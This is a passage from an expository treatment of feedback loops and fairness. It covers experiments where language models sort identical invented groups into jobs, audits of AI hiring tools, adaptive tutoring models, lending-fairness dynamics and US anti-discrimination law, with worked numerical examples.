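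Wu and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families, plus the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Within families, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, so Claude 3 Haiku must have been close to random. The models ranked in nearly the reverse order on BBQ, a standard test of social bias in which a model answers separate questions and gets no feedback on its decisions. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models again stratified more than their predecessors. Developers have since released stronger models.

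Wu and colleagues checked in two ways whether the models associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start. First, they compared runs of the same model and found that the group assigned to each class usually changed from run to run, about as much as it did between people. Second, they had each model make 400 separate first hires, with no earlier results to learn from. The index for these hires was below 0.25 for every model, which they take as evidence that the models had no initial associations.

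The second check is weaker than it looks because the random baseline of 0.25 applies to 40 hires. With 400 independent random hires, the expected score is about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19, so these models probably had slight initial preferences. Claude's assignments under the same prompt were also the most consistent across runs. The explanation based on early results remains well supported for most of the other models and prompts.

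When the applicants instead had real group labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and the jobs were stereotypically associated with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52 and made much the same assignments in every run. In this setting, the models were mostly repeating existing stereotypes. A firm that used such a model would start with an unequal belief about the groups before it learned anything from its own hires.

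### Whether the models made a mistake

When every hire succeeds with probability 0.9, the consultant can expect 36 successes whatever it does. Sorting the groups does not reduce this number, so nothing in the stated goal discourages it. The high scores show that the models repeat early successes, but not that they perform their assigned task badly.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which exploring could improve hiring. Each group had a 90% success rate in a different class of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and doubling the number of hires did not improve their accuracy.

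However, no one could have done very well on this task with so few hires. With 80 hires there are 20 per class, so a consultant who tried every group equally often would see each group five times in each class. Choosing the group with the best record would then be right about 39% of the time, or about a third of the time with 40 hires. The models did worse than this equal sampling would have.

### What reduced the sorting

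Asking the models to reason in writing before each answer usually lowered the index a little. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, lowered it significantly in only one of the four models tested. In both cases the models still sorted the groups far more than random assignment would.

Lowering the success rate to 10% had a larger effect, because a model that keeps failing has to try something else. For Llama 4 Maverick, the index was 1.23 with direct answers but 0.31 with written reasoning. GPT-4o was the fairest model at this success rate, but its index rose to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with written reasoning when each occupation had a different rate, based on GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do the job.

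Information about individuals also lowered the index. In a variant where the models placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Success was random in all these runs, so age and education were no more informative than tattoos. The models probably relied more on age and education because they seemed relevant, and therefore relied less on ethnicity. A model with a lower index may still be drawing conclusions from chance results, but about age instead of ethnicity.

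Wu and colleagues tried four changes to the instructions. Asking the models to be fair, telling them that they valued equality, and describing the city as one that valued diversity had limited and uneven effects. The fourth change was a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired in that class of job. With this bonus, nearly every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people did when playing for the same bonus.

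The bonus rewards an even allocation. Each class has ten jobs, and giving all ten to one group earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.9 points. Spreading them as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Over four classes the difference is about 15 points, which is large compared with the 36 expected from successful hires. A model can earn the bonus without changing its beliefs about any group, so the result shows that the models follow a measurable goal, but not whether their beliefs became more accurate. When Wu and colleagues built in real differences between the groups, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

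Both sets of experiments support one part of a feedback model, the data rule. A decision-maker that learns only from its own choices can come to treat identical groups differently. The experiments do not test the response rule, because the invented applicants never train, give up or copy one another. The decision-maker also learns immediately how each hire turned out, while a real employer may wait months to find out.

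### One gap, several explanations

In field data, a researcher usually starts with a gap and has to infer its cause. Suppose a lender's records show group A's repayment rate rising from 50% to 52% in a year and group B's from 30% to 32%. These figures exactly fit both a symmetric rule, under which every group gains two points, and the earlier asymmetric rule, under which each group moves a fifth of the way towards its own ceiling (60% for A and 40% for B).

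Another year of data would not show whether the groups have separate ceilings or follow a common rule. Under separate ceilings, the next rates would be 53.6% and 33.6%, which would rule out a constant gain of two points. But the data could still fit a common rule under which a group gains 2 points at 30% or 50% and 1.6 points at 32% or 52%. Because A stays between 50% and 60% and B between 30% and 40%, the two groups never have the same rate, so a sufficiently flexible common rule can fit their entire history. The claim that both follow one rule can be tested only when their rates overlap. If a training programme raised B to 50%, separate ceilings would bring it down to 48% in the next round, although A had risen from 50% to 52%.

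This is an *identification problem*, in which different causes produce the same data. The table below compares four causes of a gap in recorded performance, each in its simplest form.

| Cause of the gap | If nothing else changes | After a one-off boost to B's performance | After a change of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal starts, with both groups moving towards the same level | The gap fades | It continues to fade from its new size | Performance stays on the same path |
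| A self-confirming belief about B | The gap lasts | A small boost fades, but one past the tipping point lasts | B's performance improves if the new evaluator expects more |
| Biased measurement of B | The recorded gap lasts | B's records still understate its performance | The recorded gap changes at once, but performance does not |
| A worse environment for B | The gap lasts | B falls back | Little changes |

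Repeated observations can separate the first cause from the other three, but telling those three apart requires a shock or a change of evaluator. Real cases also combine these causes. In the tutoring simulation of Kamalov and colleagues, biased grading led to easier questions, which produced a real difference in ability. If people copy their peers, as in Raab and Liu's model, unequal starting points can produce a gap that does not fade.

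The shock must also be unrelated to how the groups would have developed without it. If a city opens a training centre where employers are already moving in, the trainees may do better because of the new jobs. The Baltimore simulation raised a similar problem, since shifting crime could have moved the patrols without any feedback.

### Changing the manager or the algorithm

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain who worked under different managers on different days. The cashiers had little control over the schedule, so their evaluator changed almost at random. The study measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how readily someone links a group with unfavourable traits.

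On days with a more biased manager, cashiers from minority groups were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' performance did not suffer. Because the comparison is between the same workers on different days, fixed differences in ability, schooling or neighbourhood cannot explain the decline. The biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

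The cashier study gives unusually direct evidence for one step in the theory of statistical discrimination, the effect of an evaluator's attitude on a worker's performance. It does not establish the whole loop. The cashiers adjusted their effort within a day, whereas workers in Coate and Loury's model decide whether to acquire a skill before they meet an employer. The study also does not show that poor performance under biased managers kept those managers biased.

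Across all days, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers outperformed majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm had set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants, so those it hired would be more able on average. As a hypothetical example, if majority cashiers averaged 100, minority cashiers might score 104 under unbiased managers and 96 under biased ones. If they spent half their days with each, they would also average 100. An auditor who compared only the averages would find no gap, even though biased managers were lowering minority cashiers' performance.

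In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman changed the learning rule instead. They used past applications for professional jobs at a large US company to compare algorithms that choose whom to interview. One type picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Another raised the scores of applicants whose prospects were uncertain, to learn more about the kinds of people the firm had rarely interviewed.

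Both kinds of algorithm selected applicants who were hired at higher rates than those the firm's own screeners selected. But the first kind selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring algorithm increased their share. Both chose from the same pool of applicants, so the difference came from how the algorithms learned and chose, as the models of selective labels predict.

Selective labels limit this evidence, because the firm knew the outcomes only of people it had interviewed and the researchers had to estimate how others would have fared. They measured quality mainly by whether the firm hired the person after the interview, and that decision could itself be biased. The comparison also used historical records, so it did not show how applicants would respond to a new algorithm over time.

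### A gap in four million applications

Much larger datasets can establish a gap more firmly without revealing more about its cause. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4 million applications screened by an AI tool from the company Pymetrics, and Stanford University (2026) reports that they found bias against Black and Asian candidates. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, the data covered 156 employers, which shared 42 models, and predated the release of ChatGPT.

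The researchers looked for *adverse impact*, a term US regulators use when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. For example, if white applicants had the highest pass rate, at 50%, a pass rate below 40% for Black applicants would count. The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026) quotes the researchers as finding that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the 26% figure as a share of applications. The share of applicants and the share of applications can differ because some people apply many times. Neither version means that the tool wrongly rejected 26% of Black applicants.

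Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026) that the study also found that people who applied to several employers were rejected by all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the largest previous study of hiring outcomes, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what would be expected from independent decisions.

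An example shows why shared models could have this effect. Suppose someone applies for three jobs and has a 50% chance of rejection from each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three employers reject the applicant is 12.5%. If all three use the same model and it always gives the applicant the same result, the chance is 50%. Total rejections could also be more common than independent decisions would produce partly because weak applicants do badly everywhere, so a high rate does not by itself prove that the model's assessments are wrong.

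Sharing a model also removes a possible source of correction. When employers judge separately, one may hire a person the others rejected and discover that the others were wrong. If they all follow a shared model that rejects this person, none of them sees how the person would have performed. An accidental belief like those in the hiring game could then become a disadvantage for a whole group across an industry.

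But the data do not show that this happened. According to Stanford University, the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. The models might have learned from a workforce that earlier hiring had made unequal, in which case their decisions could be part of a feedback loop. They might measure some groups less accurately, or reflect differences in schooling that arose before anyone applied. Any of these could produce the same pass rates, even the first time an employer used the tool, before its decisions had affected anybody.

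Employers and vendors hold records that could narrow the possible explanations for the gap. If the gap came from retraining on the tool's own selections, it should change from one version of a model to the next. Because many people applied to several positions, researchers could also compare how different models rated the same person, holding the applicant's history constant. If an employer briefly ignored the tool for a random sample of applicants, it would learn how some of the applicants the tool rejected perform.

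### Students and the claim of a common rule

Education data provide a long record of each person's progress, which hiring data usually lack. Adaptive tutors use models fitted to such records to choose a student's next exercise based on their earlier answers. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, studied what happens when developers try to make these models fair by removing whatever distinguishes the groups. They used data from ASSISTments and Eedi, two online learning platforms, and from OULAD, a dataset on university distance learners.

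In all three datasets, the altered models predicted almost no gap between the groups, although the students' results showed one. Hounzinhin and colleagues explain that the groups differed mainly in how much they already knew. Removing the information that separated the groups therefore also removed most of the information that predicted a student's next answer.

This result shows how a symmetric model differs from one that leaves out group differences. In a symmetric model, the groups can start with different knowledge, so the model can predict a gap. The altered models predicted equality because their designers had removed all group differences, including those in starting knowledge, so their failure is not evidence against a common rule.

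Hounzinhin and colleagues calculate how much accuracy the removal must cost. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the students, Δ the gap forecast by the best model, and R² the share of the variation in group membership that the students' records explain. For a predictor that cannot see the group label, removing the average gap adds at least

p₀p₁Δ²/R²

to the mean squared error. With equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.25, the cost is 0.01. If R² is only 0.1, it rises to 0.025. The cost is higher when the records reveal little about group membership, because the model then has to correct the gap through a poor substitute for the label and must distort more predictions to do it. In one neural network that predicted students' next answers, a correction that removed the gap added 0.021 to this error on average.

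The altered model consistently overestimates how well students who are behind will do. A tutor that helps students with low predicted success will therefore help them less, and one that ends practice once predicted mastery reaches a set level will stop too soon. In a simulated tutor, the goal and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the developers had removed the group information.

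To test the claim that groups differ only in where they start, a researcher would fit one rule to all students, forecast the gap from their actual starting points, and then repeat this with a separate rule for each group. If group A starts at 0.6 and group B at 0.5, a common rule that moves everyone a fifth of the way towards the same level each term leaves a gap of 0.011 after ten terms. If the separate rules move A towards 0.7 and B towards 0.5 at the same rate, the gap is 0.189. Different starting points then account for about 6% of the forecast gap, and different rules account for the rest.

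A result like this would count strongly against a model in which groups obey the same rule and differ only in initial knowledge. It would still not show an innate difference, because the fitted rules also reflect factors missing from the data. For example, each student might move towards a level set by their school, 0.8 in well-funded schools and 0.4 in poorly funded ones. If three quarters of A and one quarter of B attend the well-funded schools, A as a whole moves towards 0.7 and B towards 0.5, as in the example. A model that included the school would need only one rule for all students. Hounzinhin and colleagues note more generally that a model fitted to incomplete features can still predict well, but that researchers cannot treat it as a full account of the underlying process.

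How researchers define the groups can also create a difference. In the ASSISTments data, Hounzinhin and colleagues grouped schools by the schools' own performance, and they warn that these groups have no demographic meaning. Sorting schools by results ensures that one group does better, even if luck produced some of the results. The Eedi and OULAD groups come from attributes recorded separately, which avoids this problem, but information about schools and homes is still missing.

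Students who change schools could provide better evidence. If members of B who move to a well-funded school progress like members of A who started there with the same knowledge, the school is the more likely explanation for B's slower progress elsewhere. If they continue to progress more slowly, the common rule still omits something, perhaps how teachers treat them, what happens at home or the effect of earlier schooling. Families who move differ from those who stay, so a lottery for school places would provide more convincing evidence than ordinary moves.

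## Use the model to test interventions

Field data often fit several explanations of a gap, but lenders and regulators still have to choose policies. A modeller can help by trying each policy under every explanation that the data leave open:

1. Fix the goal. Equal acceptance rates, equal qualification rates and higher qualification rates are different goals, and a policy can approach one while moving away from another.
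2. Apply the policy and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
3. Run the model until the state settles.
4. Lift the policy and run the model again to see whether the gains last.
5. Repeat with another response rule or data rule.

The model's state does not always settle. In a simulation based on reoffending data, Zhang and colleagues tried 125 versions of one kind of response rule, and the rates kept oscillating in 29% of them. A modeller who stopped such a run at an arbitrary round could reach almost any conclusion, so reporting the whole cycle is safer.

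### When extra lending helps and when it harms

Liu, Dean and colleagues judge a policy by how it changes a group's average credit score over one round. In the earlier example, repayment raises a score by 50 points, default lowers it by 100, and the bank breaks even on borrowers who repay with probability 0.9. Suppose that repayment probabilities in group B are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the bank accepts the best share b of the group. B's average score then changes by

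50b − 75b².

A profit-seeking bank accepts 10% of group B, which raises the group's average by 4.25 points. The gain peaks at 8.3 points when the bank accepts a third of the group. It drops below 4.25 points once the bank accepts more than 57%, and becomes a loss above 67%.

How much a fairness rule changes the bank's acceptance rate for one group can depend on the size of the other group. Suppose everyone in A repays with a probability between 0.9 and 1, again spread evenly, so the bank would like to accept all of A. Under demographic parity, it must choose one acceptance rate for both groups, and it chooses a higher rate when A is larger because refusing members of A then costs it more.

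| A's share of applicants | Acceptance rate in both groups | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | +6.6 |
| 90% | 53% | +5.5 |
| 93% | 61% | +2.4 |
| 95% | 69% | −1.2 |

*Equality of opportunity* is a weaker version of equalized odds. It only requires that, among people who would repay, the bank accepts the same share of each group. When A makes up 95% of applicants, this rule leads the bank to accept 53% of B, and B's average rises by 5.5 points. When A makes up 99%, this rule also harms B. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that either criterion can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank that only maximises profit cannot lower the average as long as its break-even point is stricter than the borrower's.

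These conclusions assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. If a refusal instead lowers the score by ten points, B's average falls by 4.8 under the profit-seeking policy and by 4.3 under demographic parity with A at 95%, so demographic parity is the less harmful of the two.

### Whether acceptance encourages or discourages

A fairness rule's effect over many rounds depends on how acceptance changes people's incentive to qualify. Mouzannar and colleagues give conditions under which groups reach equal qualification rates without a fairness rule, and they find that demographic parity can then make those rates unequal.

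In an invented example, as in the earlier illustration of their model, the institution can see who is qualified, and A makes up 70% of the population. Each group's qualification rate in the next round is 80% minus 0.4 times the share of its unqualified members whom the institution accepts. Without a constraint, the institution accepts only qualified people, and both groups reach 80% after one round. Under demographic parity, with A starting at 60% and B at 40%, it accepts all qualified people and a third of B's unqualified members. A still reaches 80%, but B reaches 67%, then falls to 64% and eventually settles at 60%, because the institution ends up accepting half of B's unqualified members every round.

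If acceptance helps people instead, the same policy closes the gap between groups faster. Suppose an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 after acceptance and 0.2 after refusal, and an accepted qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9. The gap then shrinks by 30% per round without the constraint and by 60% with it. Mouzannar and colleagues also find cases where parity brings the groups together at a lower level than before, and others where it raises every group and benefits the institution too.

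Zhang and colleagues call the two effects "lack of motivation" and "leg-up". They study groups that have the same score distributions given qualification but respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity either widen the long-run gap or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates, and either narrow it or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates. The group that was behind does not overtake the other in either case.

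If the groups would have become equal without intervention, both demographic parity and equality of opportunity preserve that equality when the groups' score distributions match and destroy it when they differ. In one case with a leg-up effect, unqualified members of B tend to have lower scores than unqualified members of A. Equality of opportunity then narrows the gap, provided that the institution values good acceptances enough, while demographic parity may overcorrect and leave A behind. All these results assume that the model has a single equilibrium.

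Thresholds also cannot always make two groups equally qualified. With the transition probabilities from the earlier comparison with Raab and Liu's model, a group ends up 18% qualified if the bank refuses everyone and 71% qualified if it accepts everyone. The bank can bring the group to any rate in between by choosing a threshold. Now suppose unqualified members of B become qualified with probability 0.05 after refusal and 0.1 after acceptance, and qualified members stay qualified with probability 0.1 after refusal and 0.4 after acceptance. B's qualification rate can then only range from 5% to 14%, so no pair of thresholds can make it equal to the rate of a group whose range is 18% to 71%. Equalising the rates would require improving B's chances of becoming or staying qualified.

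### When fairness costs the lender less

On a fixed population, a fairer policy normally reduces the lender's profit. Valdrighi and colleagues show when this stops being true once applicants return with new scores. It depends mainly on what happens to an applicant at the lender's break-even point.

Suppose, as before, that the bank earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. An applicant who repays with probability 0.9 brings no expected profit now. If they repay and this raises their probability to 0.95, the next loan earns 5 on average. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and earns nothing. Accepting the applicant now is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the next round, while a refused applicant still brings no expected profit. A bank that gives fairness a little weight accepts more people near this break-even point in the disadvantaged group and can end up with a more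 profitable population.

Valdrighi and colleagues count the lender's costs only after the population has changed. A real bank also bears the first round's losses on applicants just below break-even. In the example, if each repayment raises the repayment probability by 0.05, two rounds of lending are profitable for applicants whose initial probability is above about 0.877, so the effect still occurs, but only for a narrow range of applicants below break-even.

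The result also depends on the definition of fairness. A *Rawlsian* policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls, tries to improve the position of the worse-off group, and in this model it never lowers either group's acceptance rate. An *egalitarian* policy tries to reduce the difference between groups and may do so by refusing more people in the better-off group. In simulations with FICO scores, repayment added 75 points, default subtracted 150 and refusal subtracted 50. With the Rawlsian goal, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was worse than some fairer policy on at least one count and better on none. At that weight, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. The egalitarian goal raised the white threshold from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the data, and the bank's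 loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

A policy that helps a lender may not help applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which scores could change only by falling after a default. Lending more to Black applicants reduced the bank's loss when the researchers measured it by the accuracy of the bank's decisions, because more of these applicants defaulted and the bank could then correctly refuse them. The apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers counted only the outcomes of actual loans.

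Jabbari and Wang define the *price of fairness* as the share of profit that a lender gives up, in the worst case, by following the best fair policy. A fair policy must leave the groups' average scores close together. In a single round, the price can approach 100% even when the groups have nearly identical score distributions. For lending over many rounds, they propose an investment policy that lends to people whose scores should rise on average, even if the lender expects to lose money on them at first. As these people approach the maximum score, lending to them becomes profitable and the gap between the groups narrows.

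The proofs need strong assumptions. If A leads by ten points on a 100-point scale, one theorem requires everyone whom the policy might select to have a default probability well below 10%. But in the lending example, the people worth investing in have default probabilities between 10% and 33%. Another theorem drops this requirement but assumes that the lender observes many loans before updating a score. With one-point gains, two-point losses and 100 rounds, each person would need roughly 70 loans per round.

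Jabbari and Wang found broader support in a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, with success probabilities that did not meet the strict assumptions. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that constrained the gap directly. The cap on scores helps reduce the gap, because a group that has reached the maximum cannot pull further ahead. The lender also has no competitors, whereas a real bank that bears the early losses may lose its borrowers to a rival once they are profitable.

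### Four policies when people copy their peers

Raab and Liu compare four policies in their imitation model, where accepted people get a higher payoff if they are unqualified than if they are qualified. The next table shows the results of applying these policies to two equally large groups with starting qualification rates of 60% and 20%, using the payoffs from the main example. Each pair of figures lists group A first.

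| Policy | Initial thresholds | Qualification rates after one round | Long-run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 0.09 and 0.09 | 62% and 21% | 63% and 22% |
| Demographic parity | 0.51 and −0.51 | 74% and 12% | 88% and almost 0 |
| Separate profit-maximising thresholds | −0.31 and 0.58 | 50% and 34% | 43% and 43% |
| Feedback control, strength 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.22 | 59% and 24% | 43% and 43% |

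Demographic parity does worst. To accept both groups at the same rate, the bank lowers its threshold for B, and unqualified members of B then do so well that their peers copy them. In the long run, the bank lends to 75% of each group although hardly anyone in B is qualified. Raab and Liu identify this as Coate and Loury's "patronizing equilibrium", in which a decision-maker keeps lowering the standard for a group and so removes its members' reason to meet a higher one.

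Separate thresholds close the gap because each group goes through the process alone and reaches the same equilibrium. At first, though, the bank accepts only 18% of B, compared with 27% under a common threshold. A regulator who looked only at these acceptance rates would choose the common threshold, which makes the gap permanent.

### Why the control rule is stricter with the group behind

Feedback control adjusts a common threshold according to the current gap. For two groups, Raab and Liu's formula gives

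change for A = −ε m_B (s_A − s_B) / [s_A(1 − s_A)]

change for B = +ε m_A (s_A − s_B) / [s_B(1 − s_B)],

where m_A and m_B are the groups' population shares and the positive number ε sets the strength of the policy. If A is ahead, s_A − s_B is positive, so the rule lowers A's threshold and raises B's. Many readers will expect the opposite.

The sign follows from the stability condition. On the stable line of equilibria, a stricter threshold makes qualification more attractive because it hurts unqualified people more than qualified ones. Being stricter with B therefore raises B's qualification rate, and being more lenient with A lowers A's. The factors s(1 − s) are there because a group changes fastest when both kinds of role model are common. The population shares make the two changes cancel in the overall rate.

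We can check this at the equilibrium of the main example, where the rates are 63% in A and 22% in B and the threshold is 0.031. With ε = 0.1, the rule lowers A's threshold by 0.088 and raises B's by 0.118. After one round, the rates are 61% and 25%, and the overall rate is still 43%. The gap halves in about five rounds. But in the first round, the bank's acceptance rate falls from 30% to 28% in B and rises from 58% to 61% in A.

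A general subsidy can protect the people in B who would otherwise lose loans. If the bank also lowers both thresholds by 0.118, B's threshold returns to 0.031 and A's falls to −0.175. Nobody loses a loan they would have received under the common threshold, but someone has to cover the bank's extra losses. In the next round, B's rate stays at 22% while A's drops to 57%, so the gap narrows only because A becomes less qualified. The subsidy therefore succeeds if the goal in step 1 was a smaller gap, but not if it was a better-qualified population.

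The policies also differ in what happens after they are lifted. Progress under feedback control lasts, because every point on the line is an equilibrium, but a general subsidy alone has no lasting effect. Raab and Liu suggest that a large temporary subsidy might reduce the gap permanently, but in their model this can happen only if the subsidy pushes the population past a tipping point. Otherwise, because the odds ratio is constant, each group's rate returns to its old value once the overall rate does.

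The control rule sometimes needs the opposite sign. In another of Raab and Liu's examples, unqualified people gain nothing from acceptance while qualified people gain a lot, so leniency encourages people to qualify. The rule then works only with a negative ε, which lowers the threshold for the group that is behind. A bank that used the wrong sign would widen the gap, so it has to know how people respond before it uses the formula.

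### When beliefs confirm themselves

Separate thresholds for each group close the gap when people copy their peers, but in the earlier example of Coate and Loury's model they keep A at 95% qualified and B near zero. A common threshold would remove that gap, though both groups might end up near zero.

Requiring equal assignment rates may not help B in this model. Suppose B is such a small part of the workforce that employers hardly change how they treat A. They give the better job to 93% of A, so they must give it to 93% of B. With almost no qualified candidates in B, they have to lower B's threshold to about −2.5. Becoming qualified then raises a B worker's chance of getting the job by only seven percentage points, and about one in 2,000 finds it worthwhile. Employers continue to believe, correctly, that almost all members of B are unqualified.

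Requiring equal assignment rates can even stop a group from recovering. A group whose rate starts at 25% is past the tipping point and would rise to 95% if employers used their most profitable threshold for it. Under equal assignment rates, almost none of its newcomers invest, and its rate falls towards zero. In this example, the same happens to a group that starts at 90%. Coate and Loury also describe conditions under which the stereotype disappears with such a rule in place. The danger is greatest when the favoured group's acceptance rate is so high that matching it requires employers to accept nearly everyone in the other group.

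### Short and drastic, or mild and lasting

If a firm has trouble judging a group's applicants because it has hired few people from that group, lowering the hiring bar for them can work. Baek and Makhdoumi find that the intervention must be large enough to push the firm's uncertainty below the tipping point. In the earlier example, the firm would have to hire more than about 1.2% of the group's applicants in a single round.

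Suppose the firm has stopped hiring from B, and a policy makes it hire 1.1% of B's applicants for ten rounds. When the policy ends, hiring falls back to zero. If the firm instead has to hire 3% for one round, its judgement improves enough that the hiring rate rises without further intervention, first to 5% and eventually to 11.6%. The one-round policy requires fewer than a third as many forced hires as the ten-round policy.

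Baek and Makhdoumi also give a simple target, which is to hire from B at A's rate for one round. If A is in the good state, this is enough to bring B there too, provided that B has a good state to reach. B has no good state if it is half the size of A. In that case, after one round at A's rate of 11.6%, hiring from B would fall to 8.6%, 7.1%, 6.0% and 5.1%, and later to zero. An evaluator who checked after two rounds might well mistake this for a success.

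The advice to keep the intervention brief depends on how quickly old information expires. In the earlier example with a longer memory, if B starts with a noise variance of 8, the firm has to hire from B at A's rate for four rounds before it can safely stop. Baek and Makhdoumi add that more interviews or more careful assessment could have the same effect as extra hiring, because the result depends on how well the firm judges the group.

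They apply their argument to US college admissions, where the Supreme Court ended race-conscious selection in 2023. They cite preliminary data showing that Black enrolment then fell at three quarters of colleges, and suggest that decades of affirmative action may not have created a self-sustaining state. But enrolment would also fall if colleges judged everyone accurately and had been compensating for unequal schooling, so the decline doesn't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that the model captures only one part of the issue.

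### Changes outside the decision rule

Some policies leave the bank's threshold alone and change the consequences of its decisions. Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, a paper written with Anette Hosoi, models mortgage lending in this way. A borrower who pays on time gains k in repayment probability, and one who pays late loses ck, where c measures how severe the penalty is. For someone who pays on time with probability π, the expected change is

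k[π − c(1 − π)].

A loan helps people on average if π exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. With c = 2, π must exceed 2/3. If a policy halves the penalty to c = 1, the threshold falls to 1/2.

Such a change can determine whether a fairness rule helps or harms a group. In the example at the start of this section, demographic parity lowered B's average score by 1.2 points when A made up 95% of applicants. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 100, the same 69% acceptance rate would raise B's average by 10.7 points.

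Zhang and Hosoi argue that any choice of threshold may be insufficient without changes of this kind. If one threshold applies to everyone and A has more people than B above every level beyond it, A's average gains at least as much as B's, as long as loans help the people at the threshold. A threshold low enough to harm borrowers could narrow the gap, but only by making A worse off.

Lowering the penalty for everyone may not narrow the gap either. Suppose k is 0.05 and the bank accepts 60% of A, who pay on time with probability 0.9, and 30% of B, who pay on time with probability 0.85. If c falls from 2 to 0.5, A's average gain per round rises from 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points and B's from 0.8 to 1.2, so A's lead grows slightly faster than before.

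The relief is worth more to each borrower in B, because borrowers in B are more likely to pay late. If relief costs the same for every borrower, the same money therefore achieves more in B. This may be one reason for Zhang and Hosoi's surprising finding that a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality will sometimes prefer to help only the disadvantaged group.

### When nobody knows the response rule

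All of these tests require a response rule, which real lenders rarely know. Valdrighi and colleagues note that existing methods for learning a fair long-term policy either require knowledge of how decisions affect people or involve trying out decisions at random. The second approach can be unethical, and few people would accept it for decisions such as granting bail.

A lender can limit the harm by experimenting only on people just below its threshold and accepting half of them at random. Nobody then loses a loan they would otherwise have received. In the lending example, a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.88 costs the bank 2 on average and raises the borrower's expected score. If acceptance raises the chance of being qualified next year from 40% to 50%, the bank would need about 400 accepted and 400 refused applicants to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 400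 loans would cost it about 800 in the same units.

This experiment would measure the direct leg-up or discouragement effect near the threshold. It would reveal little about imitation, because a few hundred loans spread across a region hardly change what anyone sees among their neighbours. To measure peer effects, the bank would have to vary its policy between whole communities and follow both applicants and non-applicants.

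If experiments are impossible, a modeller can look for a policy that does acceptably under every plausible rule. In both versions of Mouzannar and colleagues' model above, whether acceptance encourages or discourages people, the groups become equal without requiring demographic parity. Requiring it speeds this up in one version and creates a lasting gap of 20 points in the other. A policymaker who could not tell which version applied might reasonably choose not to require parity and accept slower progress. This choice is cautious but not neutral, since the burden of waiting falls on members of B.

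### What US law allows

Many of the policies in this section set a different threshold for each group, and US law restricts this when the groups are defined by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes an exception for certain special-purpose credit programmes, but for-profit lenders can offer these only under standards set by the regulator.

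The rule for hiring is more explicit. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores for" them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A threshold on a hiring model's score looks much like a cutoff score.

Neither provision exempts a policy that would reduce a gap later. Under demographic parity, a refused member of A could object that the bank would have accepted the same score from a member of B. Under Raab and Liu's control rule, a refused member of B could make the same complaint about A, even though the rule exists to help B. Raab and Liu's groups are communities, not races, so a bank might try setting thresholds by neighbourhood, but that could still be unlawful if neighbourhood stands in for race.

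Employers and lenders can still change things that apply to everyone, such as default penalties or how carefully they assess applicants, and they can recruit more widely. Baek and Makhdoumi treat equal hiring rates as a benchmark that a firm might reach through broader recruitment, and do not propose a quota.

The legal restriction matters less if employers' beliefs are self-confirming, because a common threshold then removes the gap anyway. If isolated communities copy their own members, the restriction may rule out both policies that would close the gap. Policymakers would then have to intervene in the communities directly, for example through local training or more contact between them.
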